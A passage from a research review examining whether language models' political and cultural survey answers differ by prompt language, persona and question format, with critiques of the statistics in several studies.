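With three possible answers and N = 5,760, the inflation is 0.030 bits for order and 0.002 for language. Order was ahead by only 0.003 to 0.028 bits in those four models, so subtracting the inflation puts language level with order in Qwen 2.5 32B and slightly ahead in the other three.

The approximation assumes 48 independent answers per order, which is probably too many. They come from eight languages with six combinations of label and ending in each, and the label and ending were almost unrelated to the answer. If the six combinations always produced the same answer, each order would have only eight independent answers, and the inflation could exceed 0.1 bits. But the inflation is smaller than the formula suggests on questions where a model hardly ever uses one of the three answers. A permutation test would correct for the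 inflation by shuffling the order tags among the answers within each language, recalculating the mutual information many times, and subtracting the average from the original estimate.

Language seems to matter at least as much as order in these seven models, but that isn't true of models in general. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, on the ten trial questions, order had an effect of 0.93 bits and language 0.015.

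Even with all 120 orders, the comparison is distorted if a model answers by position more often in some languages than in others. Across all the orders, 40% of these position-based answers fall on the two "agree" options, 20% on the neutral one and 40% on the two "disagree" options. Because they add equally to both sides, they can overturn a neutral majority but can't turn agreement into disagreement. On the question of ailing parents, Llama 3.1 8B agrees in three languages and disagrees in five. That is therefore better evidence of a real split than Qwen 2.5 32B's divisions, which are all between the neutral answer and one side.

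### Few differences among Western languages

Weeber and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result with 239 policy statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They controlled for wording better by reusing Ceron and colleagues' paraphrases, reversals and prompt templates, which gave 516,240 answers per model in each language.

Across the six models that passed a stability filter, no language differed significantly from English in overall left–right stance. The clearest difference by topic was on environmental protection, which the models favoured more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. In 48 separate tests, one for each model on each of eight policy areas, the only significant differences between languages were for Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 on environmental protection and the welfare state. The models differed from one another far more often.

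The environmental result is compatible with the agreement that Labat and colleagues found, because a model can support environmental protection in every language and still support it more consistently in German.

A different choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies, because both included Llama 3.1 8B. The model took opposite sides on family duty depending on the prompt language in the first study, but showed no significant difference between languages in any policy area in the second. The choice of topics may explain part of the disagreement, since voting questionnaires ask more about taxes and migration than about caring for one's parents. Several features of the second study could also have kept it from detecting differences.

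Its models could only agree or disagree. Many of the splits in the first table are between agreement and neutrality. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, agreed with the statement about ailing parents in three languages and was neutral in five, but it might well have agreed in all eight without a neutral option. Repeating each prompt restores some of the lost detail, because a model with a weak tendency to agree or disagree may change its answer between runs.

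Averaging also hides differences between prompt languages. Each policy area combines 16 to 55 statements, so a model that is more favourable to one welfare policy in Spanish and less favourable to another can show no difference overall. The models that Won and colleagues tested changed sides on some dilemmas between Korean and English, which an average over all the dilemmas could have missed.

The test for individual models was also weak. Weeber and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the five languages as unrelated samples, even though the statements were the same in each. Suppose a model's positions on 16 migration statements, on a scale from −1 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.6. Switching language shifts them by 0.2 on average, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2. A comparison of two unrelated samples has a margin of error of about 0.42, which is too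 large to detect the average shift. Comparing the two languages statement by statement reduces the margin to 0.10, which is small enough to detect it.

The filter's effect is harder to judge. Models passed a similar number of stability tests in every language, so the filter probably didn't reject models for being unstable in just one of them. But the nine rejected models include all five from Occiglot, a family built for European languages. Four of those five are bilingual, and one might expect a difference from English to appear in bilingual models.

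Finally, the five languages are closely connected, and developers have plenty of training text in all of them. Weeber and colleagues say that Chinese or Arabic could give different results. Guey and colleagues' geopolitical questions point the same way, since answers shifted far more in Mandarin than in Portuguese. (The Mandarin shift also reflects the subject, which was disputes between the United States and China.)

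### Training in English moves every language

Finding no significant difference between languages is weak evidence that a model has one set of opinions, so Weeber and colleagues also tried to change the opinions. They used sentences from English-language party manifestos to build two sets of 20,000 examples, one favouring left-wing answers and the other right-wing ones. They then trained on these sets with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two possible replies. If a model kept separate opinions for each language, training in English should have changed only the English answers.

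Training shifted Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B politically left or right in all five languages. Afterwards, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, but Llama's answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages after the right-wing training. The training examples used the same templates as the test, so the models might have learned a rule for this kind of question rather than new opinions. However, their short essays on policy also shifted.

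This is good evidence that opinions in different languages are connected, but not that they are identical. If a model's German and English answers start 0.2 apart and both move by 0.5 in the same direction, they are still 0.2 apart. A model whose answers in every language shift after English training could therefore still have the splits that Labat and colleagues found.

### When scores move but rankings don't

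Didenko and colleagues tested eleven models on their GYROval benchmark in English and in Russian translation. The benchmark has two axes with 112 scenarios each. A model's score on each axis is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the emancipative option over the obedient one, or the secular option over the sacred one.

In Russian, ten of the eleven models moved towards the emancipative end and seven towards the secular end. The shifts averaged 0.029 in size on the first axis and 0.036 on the second, and the largest was 0.071, for DeepSeek V3.2. Since the models gave almost the same answer to a scenario every time, a shift of 0.029 amounts to a net change on about three of the 112 scenarios. The Russian text of three scenarios seems to be incomplete, so translation faults could account for part of the shift.

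When the researchers analysed the results by scenario, two of the 22 differences were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Neither was significant after correction for 22 tests. Eleven differences were significant after correction, but only when every repeated response counted as separate evidence.

Ten of the eleven models shifted in the same direction, which is more suggestive. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time. But they were all given the same Russian translation, and two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers in English. A flaw in the translation would shift the models in the same direction, just as a real language effect would.

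The ranking of the models was fairly stable between English and Russian. The rank correlation was 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one, where 1 would mean an identical order. This seems to contradict Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri's Political Compass study, in which four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and each of the other languages.

The shifts themselves were about equally large. Switching to Spanish moved the Political Compass models by an average of 4% of the economic scale, and in GYROval the averages were 3% and 4%. What differed was the distance between the models. Two models swap places only if

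shift of the lower model − shift of the higher model > gap between them

In English, the average gap between the Political Compass models on the economic axis was smaller than the typical shift between languages. In GYROval, scores across all twenty models ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, a spread about nine times the typical shift. A shift shared by all the models also leaves their order unchanged. The many reversals among the five Political Compass models therefore mostly reflect how close their English scores were, and the stable ranking in GYROval doesn't show that language had less influence there.

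Didenko and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why Trhlik and colleagues found unstable rankings among nine models whose scores were often within 0.3 percentage points of each other. They also warn against reading much into the middle of their own ranking, where models moved many places when the scenarios gave them a different role. Switching between judging someone else's behaviour and acting for a user changed the average score by 0.22, several times as much as switching to Russian.

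An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that changing the prompt language often changed the answers more than changing the model did. That study used short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. Didenko and colleagues think the new benchmark is less sensitive to language because it uses scenarios, but it also draws on a different theory and tests a different set of models, which could also explain the difference.

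### English and Chinese

Han and Liu also claim that language matters more than the choice of model, in a preliminary draft titled *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3 up to 260 World Values Survey questions, 300 times each, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They took the wordings from the survey's own questionnaires for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan.

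They compared answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the distributions P and Q. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) on its own, the result stays finite when an answer has zero probability in one distribution. Between English and Chinese, it was close to zero for most questions and large for a minority. Yet in Han and Liu's map of all the model–language combinations, the points grouped by language, not by model.

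These results are consistent because the map is based on squared differences summed over all the questions, so a few dozen strongly affected questions can separate the languages even if most answers barely change. "Language dominates" is therefore a fair summary of the map but misleading about a typical question. Whether language dominates also depends on which models are compared, since differences between languages stand out more when the four models have similar views.

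The two Chinese versions are a partial check on translation. They gave very similar results, so an odd phrase in only one of them is unlikely to explain the gap from English. But both comparisons use the same English text, as with the French and Spanish versions of the Political Compass, so odd wording in the English could affect both. The 300 repeats measure sampling noise well, but Han and Liu report no results with reordered options or reworded questions.

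Missing answers complicate another English–Chinese comparison. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in each language. Chinese prompts tended to raise scores for loyalty, authority and purity and to lower those for fairness. The profiles differed more between languages than between repeated runs, and GPT-5.4 changed least.

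But the models left 17.2% of the items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%, so its English averages cover about two thirds of the items and its Chinese averages nearly all of them. Loyalty and purity, two of the scores that rose, were among the dimensions with the most missing answers. Part of the change could come from differences in which items the models answered in each language.

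A model's ability in a language can also affect its scores. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas about twelve Chinese social values, such as harmony and dedication, and had language students check the translations from Chinese into five other languages. Two Qwen models had similar scores for agreement with these values in every language. Mistral 7B scored lowest in Chinese, at 63.6, compared with 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. The Chinese score should have been the highest if prompting in a language simply brought out its speakers' culture. Developers trained Mistral 7B mainly on English text, so it may have understood the Chinese dilemmas poorly.

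### Dozens of languages

The more languages researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Helwe and colleagues' 33 machine-translated versions of the Political Compass give 528 pairs of languages to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 pairs would differ significantly even if language had no effect, not counting any differences caused by translation errors.

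*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gives a 95% interval for the average political stance in each of more than 30 languages. Many of the intervals include zero, so the data don't clearly show whether the average stance in those languages is left or right of centre. Testing whether two languages differ requires a separate interval around the difference between their answers to the same 62 statements.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses eleven paraphrases of every Political Compass statement in 14 languages. This controls better for the effects of particular wordings, but paraphrases can't correct a faulty translation.

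In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with survey respondents around the world. They asked it how justifiable acts such as bribery, abortion and divorce are, on a scale from 1 to 10, using each country's official questionnaires and averaging ten runs. The model's answers varied by language, but they differed less between Western and other countries than the respondents' answers did. On cheating and bribery, the model answered close to "never justifiable" in every language.

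Some of that compression follows from the design. A model that receives only the language gives the same answers for every country where people speak it, even if those countries differ widely. Sampling noise, by contrast, makes languages look different. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, two languages with identical underlying answers would appear about 0.45 points apart on the study's distance measure. The language groupings that Vicario and colleagues found did not clearly follow language families. Noise would produce that pattern, but uneven training data could too.

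### The claims compared

| Claim | Controls applied | Controls missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on work and family duty differ among eight European languages (Labat and colleagues) | Human translations, all answer orders, two kinds of label | Paraphrases, reversed statements, written answers | Probable where a model switches between agreement and disagreement, doubtful where it switches to neutral |
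| Answers on sex discrimination, same-sex parents and environmental taxes do not (Labat and colleagues) | The same | The same | Holds for the seven models |
| Western languages hardly differ in political stance (Weeber and colleagues) | Paraphrases, reversals, both answer orders, repeats | Neutral option, test that pairs the statements, less stable models | Holds for average stances, not for single statements |
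| Russian shifts scores but largely keeps the ranking (Didenko and colleagues) | Matched scenarios, repeats, analysis by scenario | Both option orders, rewording | The broad ranking holds, the shifts are unproven |
| Spanish and French shift Political Compass scores (Levy Yeyati and colleagues) | Retranslation, rewording, second questionnaire | Reversed statements | Best supported for Mistral Large in Spanish |
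| Models are more pro-Chinese in Mandarin (Guey and colleagues) | Both directions of each comparison, control language, repeats | A way to separate opinion from agreement with particular claims | Holds for the disputes tested, not for values in general |
| Language matters more than model in English and Chinese (Han and Liu) | Official wordings, two Chinese versions, 300 repeats | Other option orders, rewording | Probable for a minority of questions |
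| Chinese raises loyalty and authority scores (Shao and colleagues) | Repeated runs, separate record of missing answers | Similar answer rates in both languages | Uncertain |
| Changing language does not reproduce national differences (Vicario and colleagues) | Official wordings, ten runs | Other models | Plausible for GPT-4o mini, but partly built into the design |

One inexpensive experiment could resolve the disagreement in the first and third rows. Both studies included English, French, German and Spanish and tested Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher could give that model the four most divided statements in these languages, along with paraphrases and reversals of each, both with and without the neutral option. If the model still took opposite sides in different languages, the larger study most likely missed such splits because it averaged over policy areas. If the splits disappeared once the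 reversed statements were included, they probably came from the model's tendency to agree with statements.

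## Which claims about a model's cultural leaning hold up

The claim that a model leans Western or resembles Finland depends on a comparison with people, unlike the claim that its answers shift between languages. In the best-known example, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a cultural map of the world.

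### How ten answers become two coordinates

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew the map from World Values Survey data. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes its two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality and a say in decisions.

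Ten questions place a respondent on the map. They cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national goals and the qualities children should learn. The calculation first standardises each answer and then adds the ten results with two different sets of weights:

z = (answer − survey average) / survey standard deviation

x = 1.81 × (w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

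y = 1.61 × (v₁z₁ + … + v₁₀z₁₀) − 0.01

The weights w and v come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums on which respondents differ most. Tao and colleagues calculated them from the answers of 393,536 respondents, then applied the same formula to the models' answers. The two sums capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so two respondents can share a point on the map and still give quite different answers.

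Changing one answer can move a model quite far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the homosexuality question has a survey average of 4 out of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a weight of 0.25 in x. Changing the model's answer from 7 to 10 then raises z by 1 and x by 0.45. GPT-4o was 4.10 from Jordan, the furthest country, but only 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, the two nearest, so a change of that size could easily give it a different nearest neighbour.

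The prompts were in English and opened with "You are an average human being" or one of nine variants, which already assigns a persona of sorts. A model that took this literally and predicted the average person's answers well would land near the world average. A model that lands far to one side may have given its own default answers or a skewed estimate of the average person's, and it is impossible to tell which from the coordinates alone.

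### The same map with twelve models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the ten questions, again in English. They used 30 variants of the system prompt, with ten wordings in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). To measure sampling noise, they also ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds.

Two models had no position on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 variants, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. The table gives the other ten models' positions with the neutral tone. Its last column shows the number of questions on which noise exceeded signal, by a measure explained below.

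| Model | x (self-expression) | y (secular) | Noisy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
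| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

All ten models have positive x values, so they all fall in the self-expressive half of the map. They split on the vertical axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Tao and colleagues also found that models varied more on this axis. "Self-expressive" is therefore a much safer description than "Protestant European", which also requires secular values.

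Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, which Nguyen and Ahmad compare to the distance between countries. Qwen 2.5 3B moved by no more than 0.11. Some of Mistral's movement may come from which prompts it answered, because it gave usable answers to the questions on God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 variants.

The two studies also use different units, so the 2.41 can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 4.10 from Jordan. Nguyen and Ahmad calculated their weights from the national averages of 88 countries instead of from individual answers, but kept the constants 1.81 and 1.61. National averages vary less than individual answers, so the same answer gets a larger z.

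### What the noise-to-signal ratio measures

Nguyen and Ahmad judge each combination of model and question by this ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompt variants. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to a question. A noise-to-signal ratio above 1 means that a model's own noise is larger than the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations and was highest for AceGPT on abortion, at 5.56.

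The ratio divides a model's noise by the spread between models, so a model can fail just because the models agree closely. If twelve models all answered close to 9 out of 10, with a spread of 0.1 between them, a model that varied by 0.15 would fail with a ratio of 1.5. Its answer would still be good evidence that it accepts whatever the question is about. Similarly noisy answers can also get different results. GPT-4o on abortion and Qwen 2.5 3B on homosexuality have almost the same total noise, about 2.0 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o fails with 1.38 and Qwen passes with 0.94, only because the twelve models disagree more about homosexuality. The ratio is useful for telling models apart, but it can't show whether a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan, because it leaves out how far apart Finns and Jordanians are.

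The ratio is strict for two reasons. First, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, it adds the two standard deviations, although independent sources of noise partly cancel. Using the square root of the sum of their squares instead would lower about a dozen of the 49 failures below 1. Second, the ratio describes a single answer, while each coordinate in the table is an average of ten. Averaging ten independent answers would reduce a ratio of 1 to about 0.3, but the real reduction is smaller because the ten wordings share a tone, and averaging them doesn't remove any effect of that tone.

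Some of the "noise" may also be a sensible response to a different request. One combative variant tells the model that it is a world citizen and should "be bold", and one of the ten questions is about national pride. A person given those instructions might well answer that question differently from a person addressed as an average human being. Calling the difference noise assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing, and nobody checked whether they do.

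The ratio also depends on how the question is worded. Nguyen and Ahmad tried a paraphrase of the survey's question on God because AceGPT refused to answer the original. When they went back to the survey's wording, the median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Format effects and the distance between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used a better test of cultural claims, comparing the effects of question format with the differences between countries. They put 180 four-point questions from the set that Durmus and colleagues assembled to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either a number or the option's text. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, about a third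 of the distance between adjacent options. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

Their formula for the size of a shift needs care:

effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

The μs are the average answers in the two formats, and the ws are each format's share of the answers. With equal shares, the formula gives half the difference between the averages, so it understates the shift. Unequal shares can also produce an apparent shift where there is none. If both averages are 0.5 but one format supplied 60% of the usable answers, the effect is 0.10, nearly as large as the benchmark. The general finding is still credible because it fits what Rupprecht and colleagues found when they reversed World Values Survey scales.

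Khan and colleagues also tested preferences without naming them in the questions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then judged 100 pairs of letters per dimension as if they were hiring. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on long-term orientation (0.770) and almost none on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy (0.015). Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects, all below 0.09. Telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager changed its preferences on three of the six dimensions. The researchers treat this change as trivial, but the two jobs give people different reasons to like a letter.

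*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also tested this claim, by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, in pairs. The model ranked the countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. This rules out a strong, openly expressed preference, though the ranking may still reflect a weak one that appears only when the model has to choose.

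A further experiment tested whether closeness to a culture on a few dimensions predicts closeness on the rest. The researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then clustered the countries using all six dimensions and again using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 only with many more, and some rise is inevitable as the smaller set approaches the full one.

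The result was much the same in the human data. A country that resembles the United States on individualism may differ from it on hierarchy, so this limit comes from Hofstede's dimensions as much as from the models. It applies equally to the ten questions behind the cultural map. A model that answers like Finns on God and abortion may not answer like them on taxes.

### A steady leaning with unsteady coordinates

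These results are consistent with a stable broad leaning. Mistral 7B has an x of 3.66, and even if its largest shift had gone entirely towards survival values, it would still have been on the self-expressive side, at 1.25. A shift of that size could have moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 2 2B, which sit closer to the middle, to the other side. On average, though, both the friendly and the combative tones moved models further towards self-expression.

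However, both map studies asked the same ten questions in English and listed the options in one order, so an artifact of the questions, language or option order would appear in every model. Ten models on the same side also provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because three are versions of Qwen 2.5 and two are versions of GPT-4o.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) adds support from a different kind of question. Four models rated how appropriate it is to do things like argue at a party, first without a named society and then for each of 90 societies. In three of the models, the ratings without a named society were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States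 second. But when the researchers compared these ratings with people's actual answers in each society, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th. The models seem to default to their own picture of American norms, which only roughly matches what Americans report.

Why the models lean this way is less clear. Tao and colleagues suggested English prompts, the training text or the American developers' values as possible causes. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training text is the cause because Qwen models, developed in China, also fall on the self-expressive side, and because AceGPT didn't move towards Arab countries. However, the Qwen models answered in English. AceGPT had no valid position, and a refusal to answer a question about national pride doesn't show whether a model's values are Arab or American.

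### What a country persona changes

Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, the average distance between its answers and those of the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, the country GPT-4o's answers had most resembled before the prompt.

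This is partly a result of geometry. When a model is already only 0.20 from Finland, almost any move takes it farther away, while at a distance of 4.10 most moves in roughly the right direction bring it closer. Wedgwood and colleagues found the same pattern with 101 questions. Forecasts of how someone from a country would answer improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. The improvements were largest on religion and smallest on questions such as trust in institutions.

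GPT-5.4 gained more from forecasting a person's answer than from playing one, and so did two of the other three models. The figures are gains in closeness to the human answers:

| | Language only | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

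After a forecast, GPT-5.4 was still 0.270 from the human answers. Much of that distance could be unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided population. On the religion question, for example, even the best possible single answer is 0.32 of the scale from the American distribution.

The same problem affects Khan and colleagues' test of steering. They asked the five models to answer as people from 15 countries, then divided the average distance between the models' and people's answers by the average distance between the countries' answers. The ratio was 6.14 with an ordinary instruction and 1.94 with a prompt that software optimised using half of the questions. They conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a culture than a model.

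If the human figures are national averages, as the 0.114 benchmark suggests, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. Individuals differ from their own national average by much more, about 0.33 for Germans and 0.38 for Americans on the religion question. A real German or American would therefore score around 2 on this ratio, so 1.94 doesn't indicate failure. On the same assumption, 6.14 would put the models nearly a full scale length from people on a typical question, further than random answers would be. Poor steering can't explain that by itself, but a mismatch in how the researchers coded the scales might.

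### How well models know the differences between societies

Eriksson and colleagues avoided the problem of single answers by asking models for averages. Their benchmark is a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. They asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating, saw two patterns in its estimates, and preregistered them as predictions for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

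The models predicted fairly well which scenarios people in a given society find acceptable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted differences between societies much less well. The spread between societies in their estimates was 43% to 49% of that in the survey, and for an average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. This correlation depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking.

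The understated spread follows from the weak correlation. A forecaster who wants to minimise squared error should shrink the differences to

best spread = correlation × true spread

GPT-5's correlation of 0.27 justifies estimates with 27% of the surveyed spread between societies, but its estimates had 49%. Given how weakly they tracked which societies differ, they exaggerated the differences if anything. Telling a model to "be more culturally distinctive" would probably make its estimates worse.

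The survey respondents were not a representative sample. They were mostly students, with an average age of 28. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead. The correlation with the students' own ratings was 0.30, hardly better.

Prompts in local languages produced more spread, but the results are a reason for caution about using language as a stand-in for culture. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four societies' languages. The first three columns give the spread between the societies as a share of the surveyed spread. The last column gives the change in the match with the survey when the prompts about each society were in its own language, with the standard error in brackets.

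| | English for all | One local language for all, average | Own language for each | Change in match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.07 (0.08) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 | +0.16 (0.16) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.00 (0.11) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.65 | +0.05 (0.05) |

Asking GPT-5.4 about all four societies in one local language produced the same spread between their ratings as asking in English. Asking about each society in its own language doubled that spread. If Turkish prompts lower every rating a little and German prompts raise them, Turks and Germans will look further apart even if the model has no information about either. The match with the survey didn't improve by more than its standard error in any of the models. A study that asked about each society only in its own language would have reported twice as much cultural variation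 for GPT-5.4.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

### Separating the country label from the language

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studied advice instead of ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts added a sentence like "I am from India", which tells the model about the user without asking it to play a role. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

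The advice averaged 3.94 for prompts in the local language without the country sentence and 3.74 with it. For English prompts with the sentence, it averaged 3.71. Adding the sentence to the local-language prompts lowered the average by 0.20, and switching those prompts to English lowered it by only another 0.03.

That 0.03 combines shifts in opposite directions. The local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.144 (p = 0.017) and Gemini's more individualist by 0.139 (p = 0.034), while GPT-5.4's shift of 0.094 was not significant. A Bonferroni correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167, so the Claude and Gemini shifts aren't significant either. The evaluation also used only ten machine-translated dilemmas, so one odd sentence could easily produce an effect of this size.

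Jeripity Venkata's main result rests on a doubtful comparison. The audit reports that all three models are more individualist than local people, by 0.76 points on average, except in Japan. It matches each dilemma to a World Values Survey question, using Q45 for attitudes to divorce, Q31 for obedience and Q75 for gender roles. Wedgwood and colleagues, who used the same wave of the survey, class Q45 under traditional authority, Q31 under gender equality and Q75 under trust in institutions. The audit also puts some countries at exactly 1.00 or 5.00 and explains these as the ends of the answer scale, but a national average could reach either end only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. Neither the 0.76-point average nor the Japanese exception is usable until someone redoes the matching.

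### Language skill and cultural fit

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested whether models that are better at a language, such as Danish, also have a better idea of what its speakers think. They prompted models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, without naming a country, and asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They used a judge model to label the imagined replies, then correlated the share in favour with real survey results.

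Google's Gemma models with better language skills fitted better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models fitted worse. Each OpenAI trend line is based on only three models, so the Dutch decline could easily be due to chance. The published version added a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

A model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its fit much better than its language skill did, partly because inconsistent answers limit how high the correlation can be. With a reliability of 0.8 for the human figures and 0.3 for the model's, even a model with perfectly Danish views would reach a correlation of only 0.49. The best fit in the study was about 0.4. A small model's low fit may therefore reflect inconsistent answers, and a larger model may fit better only because it answers more consistently.

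Rystrøm and colleagues also provide some of the evidence from other languages that the map studies lack. They tested whether each of six models was closer to American values than to the values of countries where the prompt language is spoken. All six were closer to American values when prompted in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. A specifically American default therefore doesn't hold across languages. A broader Western default might, but this study can't settle that because most of its countries are Western.

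### The claims in order of strength

The claim that models lean towards self-expression has the most support, at least in English. The leaning persisted when the model, tone and wording changed, and the everyday-norms study found a related default using different questions. Asking the ten map questions in several languages with the scales reversed could still show that the claim is wrong.

Giving a model a persona from a named country reliably changes its answers, usually by more than switching the language does. The persona tends to bring the answers closer to that country's when the country is far from the model's default, especially on religion. But the model can't represent every country this way, as Finland and the Algerian–Saudi comparison show. Researchers should report the distance before and after for each country, because the average can improve while results get worse for the countries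 nearest the default.

Whether a ranking of models holds up depends on how far apart they are. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 4.8 units apart on the horizontal axis, about twice the largest tone shift, so their order is probably safe. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B have the same position on that axis, so they can't be ranked on it. Didenko and colleagues' largely stable ranking in English and Russian is consistent with this, since their models were also widely spread. In the audit of advice, Gemini scored 0.43 to 0.46 lower on individualism than the other two models. The problem with the survey questions doesn't affect that comparison, because the same questions were subtracted for all three models.

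The claim that a model is closest to a named country, such as "GPT-4o is closest to Finland", is the weakest of the four. Andorra was only 0.01 further away, and a single changed answer can move a model by more than that. The countries in Rystrøm and colleagues' study mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that resembles one of them will resemble several. The human averages may not be fully comparable either, a point on which survey researchers disagree. Listing the ten nearest countries, with the number of prompt variants in which each came first, would be more accurate than naming one.
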